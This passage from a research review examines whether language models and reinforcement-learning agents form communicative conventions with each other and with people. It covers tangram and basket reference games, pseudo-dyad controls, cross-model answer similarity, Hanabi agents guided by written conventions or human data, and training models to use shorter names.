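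Reasoning may account for some of the gap. In their follow-up, Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to low, medium or high. Accuracy in the fourth round was 92, 92 and 100 percent, compared with 77 percent without reasoning. The decline in accuracy largely disappeared, though each setting again had only one or two runs. Zeng and colleagues saw no sign of growing common ground, since accuracy didn't rise steadily and the descriptions stayed long.

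The instructions could also have misled the models. The original prompt said that feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 appeared each round in a new order. A model that took this literally had no reason to reuse a name.

Researchers from both teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 sessions with pairs of copies of GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5, using baskets, fixed roles and five rounds. They compared two kinds of prompt. Under the implicit prompt, the director had to be concise but informative. The explicit prompt, adapted from Jones and colleagues' humanlike one, required descriptions of only one or two words in later rounds.

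With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and these numbers fell only modestly over time. The explicit prompt cut the average by 63 percent for GPT-5.2 and 76 percent for GPT-5.5. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 needed fewer than three words per basket, using names such as "bunny red eye", and accuracy was still 97.5 percent. Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the difference in prompts explains why the earlier studies disagreed.

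This explanation fits the length of the descriptions well. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, which had no instruction to shorten, machine pairs stayed as wordy as those in the study by Zeng and colleagues. But the explanation doesn't account for the disagreement about accuracy, because accuracy in the new study was high with both prompts. Baskets and fixed roles alone can't have caused the earlier decline either, since the new study used both.

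A more likely cause is the changes the joint study made for every pair. Zeng and colleagues had shown each round's picture only once, as a person would see it. In the joint study, the models kept the pictures from earlier rounds, marked to show which placements were right. In the new prompts, the researchers also correctly told the models that the same baskets recurred, and told them to reuse useful names in later rounds. The researchers didn't test these changes separately, so it isn't clear which mattered.

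Zeng, Paige and colleagues doubt that even the short names reflect common ground, because the models shortened them only when told to. They think people shorten a name once they have evidence that their partner understands it. They also warn that shortening a name too early could harm a partner who sees the object differently. Testing two copies of one model is unlikely to expose this problem, and the study included no people.

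### Removing the shared history

Two partners who describe the same object in the same words may have learned those words from each other or come up with them separately. Wang and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with a control they call a pseudo-dyad, an artificial pair made from two real pairs.

Suppose one pair has come to call a tangram "the batman" and another pair calls it "the crown". The researchers take a round about this figure from each pair, at about the same point in the session, and treat the two rounds as one conversation. Both speakers in this artificial pair have described the figure before, but neither has heard the other's name for it. They should share fewer words than real partners do if shared words come from partners' history together, and about as many if the words come from the figure itself or from a common style of description.

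Wang and colleagues built 21 pseudo-dyads from recordings of 42 human pairs, and 20 from games between copies of GPT-5 with reasoning set to high. They combined only rounds that had the same target and were at most two rounds apart in their sessions. Where possible, they also matched the number of turns and whether the matcher had succeeded.

They then counted the turns that contained an expression both partners used, treating near-equivalents such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape" as the same. About one in five turns in real human pairs contained such an expression, 6.85 times the odds in the human pseudo-dyads. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so one in five is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing by 6.85 gives odds of about 0.036, so roughly 3.5 percent of turns in the pseudo-dyads would contain a shared expression.

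For GPT-5, the average was 97.9 percent in real pairs and 98.2 percent in pseudo-dyads, with no detectable difference between them. The copies used the same words whether or not they had played together.

The result is striking, but the measure could hardly have shown anything else. With both figures so close to 100 percent, there was no room for a shared history to add much. A GPT-5 turn was also about 59 words long and a human turn about seven, or 8.4 times shorter. Two GPT-5 turns therefore offer about 8.4 × 8.4, or 70, times as many chances for a match. If the chances were independent, the human pseudo-dyads' 3.5 percent would become

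1 − (1 − 0.035)⁷⁰ ≈ 0.92

So length alone could, by a rough estimate, produce about 92 percent overlap between models that had never interacted, which suggests that high overlap between wordy models is almost meaningless. A second measure, how much shared material the partners used over time, left more room for a difference. Real GPT-5 pairs scored modestly higher on it than pseudo-dyads in the middle rounds, so shared history may have had a small effect.

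Changes in description length don't have this ceiling, and they support the same conclusion. People used an average of 29 words to describe a piece the first time and 15 the second, while GPT-5 used 72 and then 69. GPT-5's success rate also fell during the session, though it was 95 percent overall, compared with 99.8 percent for people.

The machine pairs had less opportunity to settle on names. Each piece had a two-letter label that the models needed for their guesses but weren't allowed to mention in conversation, and a session ended as soon as a director revealed one. As a result, the pieces that came up were mentioned only 1.7 times each on average, compared with 3.9 times in human sessions. The instructions also gave the models no reason to be brief, but people weren't told to be brief either, and they nearly halved the length of their descriptions by the second mention.

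Similarity and responsiveness can also diverge in ordinary dialogue. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that replies from sixteen models resembled the preceding turn more closely in words and meaning than human replies did. Training models to follow instructions increased the total overlap in sentence structure but reduced the part that depended on what the partner had just said.

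### Three explanations of machine agreement

Two language models may agree because they are the same model, because different models have learned similar habits from similar training data, or because they have adapted to each other. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Two copies, first meeting | Models from two developers, first meeting | A copy replaced by another copy mid-game | A model with a person |
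|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | Good | Poor | No loss | Poor |
| **Same training data** | Good | Good | No loss | Good only where people share the habit |
| **Adaptation** | Poor | Poor, then better | Loss, then recovery | Poor, then better |

Copies of one model can agree without interacting. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies play games in which each made a single choice without communicating, knowing that the other player was the same model. In most of the two-player games, many models scored above a baseline from standard game theory, especially when they had to choose the same action. In some games where they had to choose different actions, models with publicly available weights scored below the baseline. The advantage mostly disappeared in larger teams. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agree more often on multiple-choice questions than a mixed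 group does.

Models from different developers also share many habits. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree". "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers to that request, so two answers chosen at random would match at least 90 percent of the time (0.95²). When the models could pick any word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

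Such habits make cross-play between developers' models a less independent test than it appears, because two laboratories that share no code may still produce models that give the answer "serendipity". Parikh compared released versions of models from successive stages of training and found that they moved most towards the common answers at the stage when they learned from example responses. The similarity may therefore come from how developers turn a model into an assistant as well as from its initial training text.

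The evidence is weaker for longer answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different models' replies to open-ended requests and found average similarities of 71 to 82 percent. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two replies to the same request will look somewhat alike. Between 20 and 32 percent of reply pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the earlier study's threshold for strong similarity. The original pairs passed it two or three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain the whole effect. The earlier study had no human answers for comparison, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) did, and found that answers from different families of models were more alike than people's answers in almost every language tested.

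Shared habits of this kind didn't make GPT-5.2 and Claude compatible in the basket task. Partners in that task have to tell 18 baskets apart and keep track of their order, and agreeing that oak is the obvious tree doesn't help much with that.

The best evidence for adaptation comes from the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. Pairs of GPT-5 copies began at 56 percent, so their shared training wasn't enough for them to understand each other at once. They then rose to 99 percent on the same ten figures, so they must have learned something during the game. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence that the pairs formed real conventions that depended on the history of the game.

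But the copies may not have learned anything specific to their partner. After the first block, each had a record that paired every figure with a description, such as one that begins with a diamond above two triangles. If the other copy gives nearly the same description next time, the matcher can find the figure by comparing the new description with the old one. Any other copy of GPT-5 with the same descriptive style would then do just as well as a partner, but a person who switches to "the ice skater" would not, because nothing in the record resembles that name.

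On this reading, the partners do adapt to each other, but this works only because they are alike. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that copies of a model succeed because the same training and prompt lead them to interpret the figures in the same ways. They conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair rather than to either partner. If so, a score from two copies measures a different pair from the one a model forms with a user.

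Swapping partners in the middle of a game, as in the human experiment with "the bell bottomed jumper" and "the anchor", would directly test whether the names are specific to the pair. If accuracy stayed at 99 percent with an equally practised new copy, they are not. Wang and colleagues' pseudo-dyads come closest to this test, but they compare only the words in transcripts, so they can't show whether the new partner would have understood.

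All three main studies used GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, and newer models are now available. Results can change quickly from one model to the next. In the joint study, GPT-5.5 used far fewer words than GPT-5.2 with the same prompt, but the study didn't include people, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5 would be a better partner for them. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) shows that a model can also be trained to form short names by rewarding both success and brevity.

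Newer models may also agree more with each other without becoming more like people. Parikh found that successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved closer to the answers most other models give, though the latest generation of Claude moved away from them. Such convergence could raise cross-play scores even if the models were no better at understanding people.

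## What helps compatibility carry over to people

Researchers have tried several ways to make agents better partners for people. Each adds something that tests between machines don't supply, such as a written set of conventions or records of how people play. Some teams then tested their agents with people, and others only with programs:

| What the agent gets | Where it comes from | Test partner |
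|---|---|---|
| **A way to compare moves with what it sees** | The design of the network | People |
| **Conventions stated in words** | A guide by human players | A rule-following bot and human proxies |
| **The same conventions plus self-play** | The guide and long practice | A rule-following bot and human proxies |
| **A simulated human partner** | Records of human games | People, and human proxies |
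| **Principles of giving way** | Good and bad encounters between people | People |
| **Examples of people shortening names** | Television scripts | A language model |
| **Pressure to be brief and understood** | Games between models | People, except for one variant |

### Seeing the same similarities

People expect a signal to resemble what it stands for, and most agents lack this expectation, according to *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a customer who shares no language with a shopkeeper waves a red hat to ask for strawberries instead of blueberries. A self-play agent is as likely to wave the hat for blueberries.

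The test used a two-player card game. Each player has five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players can see both hands, but only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of their own cards, and the pair scores 1 if the guesser then picks a card that matches the target.

In one sample deal, the target is 2B. The hinter has 1C, 1B, 3B, 2C and 1A, and the guesser has 1B, two 2Cs and two 2Bs. The hinter has no 2B to show, but showing 3B would probably work. The 3B shares a letter with the guesser's 1B and 2Bs, but the guesser can rule out 1B because a hinter who meant that card would have shown their own 1B.

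A standard network takes in the visible cards and puts out a list of values, one for each move. Nothing tells it that the move "show 3B" has anything to do with the letter B. Ma and colleagues instead described each move by the same features as the cards and fed it in alongside them:

Q_k = MLP( Mean( Attention(O₁, …, O_n, A_k) ) )

O₁ to O_n are the cards the agent sees, and A_k is the card that move k would show or guess. An attention step compares each of these cards with every other. The network averages the results, and a small standard network (MLP) turns the average into Q_k, the expected score of move k. The agent calculates this score for every move and picks the move with the highest one.

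Both kinds of agent trained by self-play. Random guessing would score about 0.28 in this game.

| Agents | Self-play | Other seeds | With human hinters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard network** | 0.85 | 0.27 | Barely above chance |
| **Comparing network, all agents** | 0.76 | 0.37 | – |
| **Those that pair similar cards** | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Those that pair dissimilar cards** | 0.72 | 0.71 | – |

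The comparing agents split into two groups, one that hinted with the card most like the target and one that hinted with the card least like it. Agents scored almost perfectly with partners from their own group and close to zero with partners from the other. The new design had reduced a vast number of private codes to two opposite conventions.

Ten students then gave hints in 15 games each and guessed from one another's hints, scoring 0.75. When agents that pair similar cards received the same hints, they scored 0.77 and chose the same card as the human guesser 81 percent of the time. The students never learned whether a guess was right, so each game counts as a first meeting. But the agents only guessed, and nobody tested whether people would understand hints from the agents.

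Ma and colleagues tested only the group they had already recognised as playing like people, so the two scores of 0.77 don't show that cross-play predicted success with people. In a version where each card had just a number from 0 to 19, agents again formed two groups, one matching the hands in the same order and the other in reverse. Agents scored 0.92 in cross-play within one group and 0.93 within the other, so there was no reason to prefer the intuitive group based on these scores. A few hints from one person would probably have been enough to choose between the groups.

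### Conventions stated in words

People who want to play Hanabi by the H-Group's system can read its guide, and so can a language model. Chirra and colleagues gave four models the guide's level 1 conventions, with worked examples, and had them write Hanabi-playing programs. The table shows each model's average scores without and then with the guide:

| Model | Other seeds | Will-Hanabi bot | Human proxies |
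|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 18.74 → 18.26 | 7.42 → 18.54 | 15.53 → 16.92 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 19.35 → 19.09 | 12.38 → 18.21 | 18.60 → 17.75 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 19.43 → 21.11 | 12.09 → 19.98 | 17.02 → 17.87 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 19.50 → 20.80 | 14.87 → 20.25 | 19.34 → 18.17 |

With the Will-Hanabi bot, which followed the same level 1 rules, every model gained more than five points. Fable's programs came within a point of the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. Cross-play between runs would have missed most of this benefit. Opus's score with other seeds fell slightly, while its score with the bot rose by almost six points.

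With the proxies, which learned from records of human games, two models scored higher when given the guide and two scored lower. Fable's drop of 1.17 points is about one and a half times its standard error, so it may be due to chance. But the guide clearly didn't help Fable's programs with the proxies as it did with the bot.

Both partners represent the conventions of the same online community, but the bot applies one fixed set of rules, while the people behind the proxies mixed techniques from many levels of the system. This may explain the difference in results, because a program that strictly applies the introductory rules may misread a hint that an experienced player means in a more advanced way. Chirra and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a developer needs to know which human conventions an agent follows, and at what level, even within one group of players.

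Written rules also do little for a model that can't apply them. When Dizdarević and colleagues added the H-Group's conventions to the instructions for DeepSeek-R1, its average score with the two-player proxies rose from 5.43 to 9.91, but it still scored zero in at least half of its games. In three-player games, its average barely changed, from 14.38 to 14.62. DeepSeek-R1 chose each move separately, whereas the newer models could test and revise a program for up to two hours before play began.

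### Adding practice to written rules

The programs follow conventions well but play weaker Hanabi than the best self-play agents. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of moves. Neural networks learn to do this over billions of steps of practice, but they can't read a guide. A hybrid method combines the two by training a network to minimise

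L(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ · L_CE(θ)

L_CE(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a_code | τ) ]

θ is the network's adjustable settings, and L_SP is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the score rises. τ is what a player has seen so far, a_code is the move the language model's program would make at that point, and π_θ(a_code | τ) is the probability that the network makes the same move. L_CE is small when the network gives the program's move a high probability. The weight λ was 0.2, so the network could still choose a different move from the program's if that move raised the score enough.

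Lerer and Peysakhovich used a similar bonus for agreeing with a small sample of recorded moves. A program can supply a move for any position the network reaches in training, not just those that came up in recorded games.

The hybrids used the same learning algorithm as the self-play agents with a large entropy bonus, which the table includes for comparison:

| Agents | Other seeds | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
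|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play, large entropy bonus** | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| **Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra's programs** | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| **Hybrid with Claude Fable 5.1's programs** | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Guidance from Astra's programs raised the score by 10 points with the proxies and by more than 17 with the bot, while the score with other seeds (cross-play) fell by 0.29. A developer who looked only at cross-play would have kept the unguided agents. Chirra and colleagues took the unguided agents from an earlier study, so other details of training may also have differed, but such large gains are hard to explain without the conventions.

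Both hybrids also scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself. They did better with the proxies than the programs that had guided them did, even though the guide alone had helped little there. Practice may have taught the networks to recover when a partner departs from the basic rules. No people played with the programs or the hybrids, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the agents would coordinate effectively with people in real settings.

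### Practising with a simulated person

An agent can learn unwritten conventions from records of human play. Researchers usually train a network to imitate people, then train a second agent, called a best response, to score as highly as possible with that network. Carroll and colleagues used this method in Overcooked.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two weaknesses of training an agent with an imitation of human players in Hanabi. The imitation often plays worse than the people it learned from, so the agent gets little practice with strong partners. Imitations also react unpredictably to unusual moves, so the agent may learn to give a strange hint that happens to make the imitation play well but would confuse a person. Hu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in an agent they trained simply to score well with the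 imitation. The two averaged 23.19 points together, while the imitation averaged only 19.72 with a copy of itself.

Their remedy is to keep the agent's moves close to human ones as well. The plain and regularised methods differ in how the agent chooses a move:

1. In both methods, a network π_BC learns to predict the moves in human games.
2. The agent plays with a fixed simulated person and estimates Q(a), the points it can expect after each possible move a.
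3. A plain best response chooses the move with the highest Q(a). A regularised one chooses the move with the highest Q(a) + λ · log π_BC(a), where π_BC(a) is the estimated probability that a person would make the move.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the λ that Hu and colleagues used, 0.1:

| Move | Expected points | Probability that a person makes it | Value after the adjustment |
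|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual hint** | 18.0 | 50% | 17.93 |
| **Strange hint** | 18.3 | 0.1% | 17.61 |

The plain agent gives the strange hint to gain an extra 0.3 points. The regularised agent gives the usual hint and would switch only if the strange one were worth over 0.62 points more.

The agent uses the same rule when it learns from the next step of a game:

Q(a) ← r + γ · Q(a′)

where r is the points the move earns at once, a′ is the agent's next move under the adjusted rule, and γ sets how much later points count. The adjustment changes which moves the agent expects to make, but Q still counts only points from the game.

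Hu and colleagues also strengthened the simulated person by letting it look ahead while staying close to human play. They varied how close it had to stay, which gave the agent partners of different skill. The finished agent also looked ahead during real games to avoid disastrous moves in unfamiliar positions.

In the first test, 56 people each played one game with a human expert, one with the plain best response, and one with the regularised agent, without knowing which was which. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

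| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beginners (17)** | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| **Intermediate players (23)** | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| **Experts (14)** | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| **Everyone, including two newcomers** | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

The two agents' overall scores are too close to rank them. The human experts were the best partners for other experts and the worst for beginners, because experts follow a few well-known systems that beginners don't know. The agents had learned from about 235,000 games on Board Game Arena, where the players are more varied and few are experts. So even a person can be a poor partner for people outside their own group, and an agent trained on human records will probably suit the kind of people in those records.

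In the second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with the regularised agent and 21.21 with the plain one. They reached a perfect score in 32 percent of games with the regularised agent and 23 percent with the plain one. Both differences favour the regularised agent, but neither is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). Hu and colleagues could not test their three changes separately, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

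The gain a best response gets from human data also depends on the amount of data. In the tests by Dizdarević and colleagues, a best response to an imitation built from the 1,858 public two-player games scored 19.41 with the proxies. With an imitation built from their full collection of about 100,000 two-player games, the score rose to 22.59, almost as high as two proxies score together. But the proxies were trained on the same collection, so the agent had trained with a partner similar to the ones it was tested with.

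### Principles of giving way

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for general principles in human encounters instead of imitating individual moves. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50, while a collision wipes out both scores and deducts a further 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian. Both players want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first, so unlike Hanabi, the game isn't fully cooperative.

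Ninety-six people played 3,456 of these games with each other, and each game lasted about six seconds. Yang and colleagues compared good and bad encounters and derived three principles from them.

One is to make the outcome predictable early. They trained a network to estimate the chances that the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first or the two collide, and measured the uncertainty by

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

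where pᵢ is the estimated probability of outcome i. If one outcome is certain, h is 0, and if all three are equally likely, it is about 1.58. In good encounters h fell quickly, and in collisions it stayed high until late.

Another is that one player should claim priority and the other should yield. Yang and colleagues gave each player an angle,

θ = arctan(r_other / r_self)

where r_self and r_other are the benefits to the player and to the other, estimated from how fast and how far each has moved. An angle near 0° means the player is pushing ahead, and one near 90° means they are giving way. The two angles add up to about 90° if the players take complementary roles, less if both push ahead and more if both hold back.

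The last principle is to respect an existing advantage. Whoever starts closer or faster usually goes first, and the car has a slight advantage because a collision harms the driver less.

Yang and colleagues put these principles into a prompt for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained small networks to copy its decisions under this prompt and three others. Twenty-four new people then played 18 games with each network. A person and the network based on the principles together scored, on average, nearly four times as much as a person and the network based on a basic prompt, and 43 percent more than two people had in the earlier experiment. People also earned more with this network than with any of the others.

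It may be fairer to compare the principles with a prompt that only told the model to put avoiding collisions ahead of going first. The principles raised the combined score by only 12 percent over that prompt, so the prompt alone had already beaten the human pairs by about 28 percent. A collision leaves a pair with −250 points, while a perfect crossing earns 150, so avoiding a few collisions can raise the average a lot. The principles still seem to add something, but most of the gain over human pairs may come from caution.

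Yang and colleagues also argue that imitation can't capture these norms, because agents trained on the human games scored lower than the agent with the principles. But the imitation agents played only against other programs in that comparison, and they might have done better with the people they had learned to imitate.

The principle about advantage also helped more reliably in tests with copies than in tests with recordings of people. When an agent played with its own copy, leaving this principle out consistently lowered the score, since two identical drivers need some difference to decide who goes first. When the language model responded to recordings of people, adding the principle to either of the others sometimes did not further reduce the estimated collision risk. A person and an agent already differ in how boldly they drive, so they may depend less on this principle.

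### Brief and still understood

The "humanlike" prompt made GPT-5's messages shorter, but people still did better with each other than with GPT-5. Two teams instead trained models to shorten names without being prompted.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used a program to search 2,000 television scripts for passages where characters mention something and later refer to it again in fewer words. They then trained a model on pairs of alternative lines for these passages. In 11,106 pairs for later mentions, they trained the model to prefer the script's short wording over a repeat of the full description. In 10,135 pairs for first mentions, they trained it to prefer the full description, because a listener can't yet know what the short name refers to.

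The models also learned to put a special marker before anything they had already mentioned. The first stage of training taught them where to put the marker and penalised them for changing their other predictions. The second stage made them more likely to produce the favoured lines and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

Hua and colleagues tested the models in a word game in which the speaker describes one of four everyday items without naming it. Each item comes up six times. Over the game, a trained version of Google's Gemma shortened its descriptions by 26 percent, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and a trained version of Meta's Llama shortened its descriptions by 14 percent. The listener's accuracy rose as the messages became shorter. The original models often wrote longer messages as the game went on.

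The listener was GPT-4o-mini, which had done about as well as human listeners in a pilot study. People were only speakers in the main experiment, and their final descriptions averaged 17.3 characters. That figure excludes the 35.5 percent of participants who kept changing their descriptions, probably because they had misunderstood the instructions. The scripts taught the models how people shorten names, but nothing in the training checked whether a listener had understood.

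*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, by Saujas Vaduguru and colleagues, builds that check into training. A speaker model and a listener model see the same four pictures, and the speaker has to describe one of them. It writes four descriptions, and the listener makes a guess from each. An invented example shows how training would use them:

| Description | Listener's guess | Result in training |
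|---|---|---|
| **Man in a blue coat flying a red kite** | Right | Rejected as too long |
| **Man with red kite** | Right | Preferred |
| **Man with kite** | Wrong | Rejected |
| **Kite** | Wrong | Rejected |

The preferred description is the shortest one that worked. Training raises its probability relative to every description that was longer or failed. The game then continues from one of the four descriptions, chosen at random, until each picture has come up five times.

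The speaker learns to use a brief name only once the listener has seen enough earlier rounds to understand it, although no step rewards the speaker for using fewer words than it did earlier in the game. Because the listener can see those rounds, a name that would have failed at first may work later, and the shortest successful description becomes shorter.

Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the speaker with people as listeners, 65 for photographs and 60 for tangrams. During a game, messages became 41 percent shorter for photographs and 29 percent shorter for tangrams, while accuracy rose by 16 and 27 percent. In the final round, people responded faster to this speaker than to speakers trained in other ways. Some of that speed must come from having fewer words to read.

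Training for both success and brevity seems necessary. A model trained only for success was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 percent during the game. A model trained only for brevity wrote messages so vague that the listener, which was GPT-5-mini rather than a person, did little better than chance.

Unlike most self-play agents, the speaker became easier for people to understand even though it practised only with another model. This is probably because it already knew human language, so a short name that worked was likely to be an ordinary phrase such as "red kite" instead of a private code. The human listeners could only click on a picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would adopt a name that a person proposed. GPT-5 often failed to do so with tangrams.
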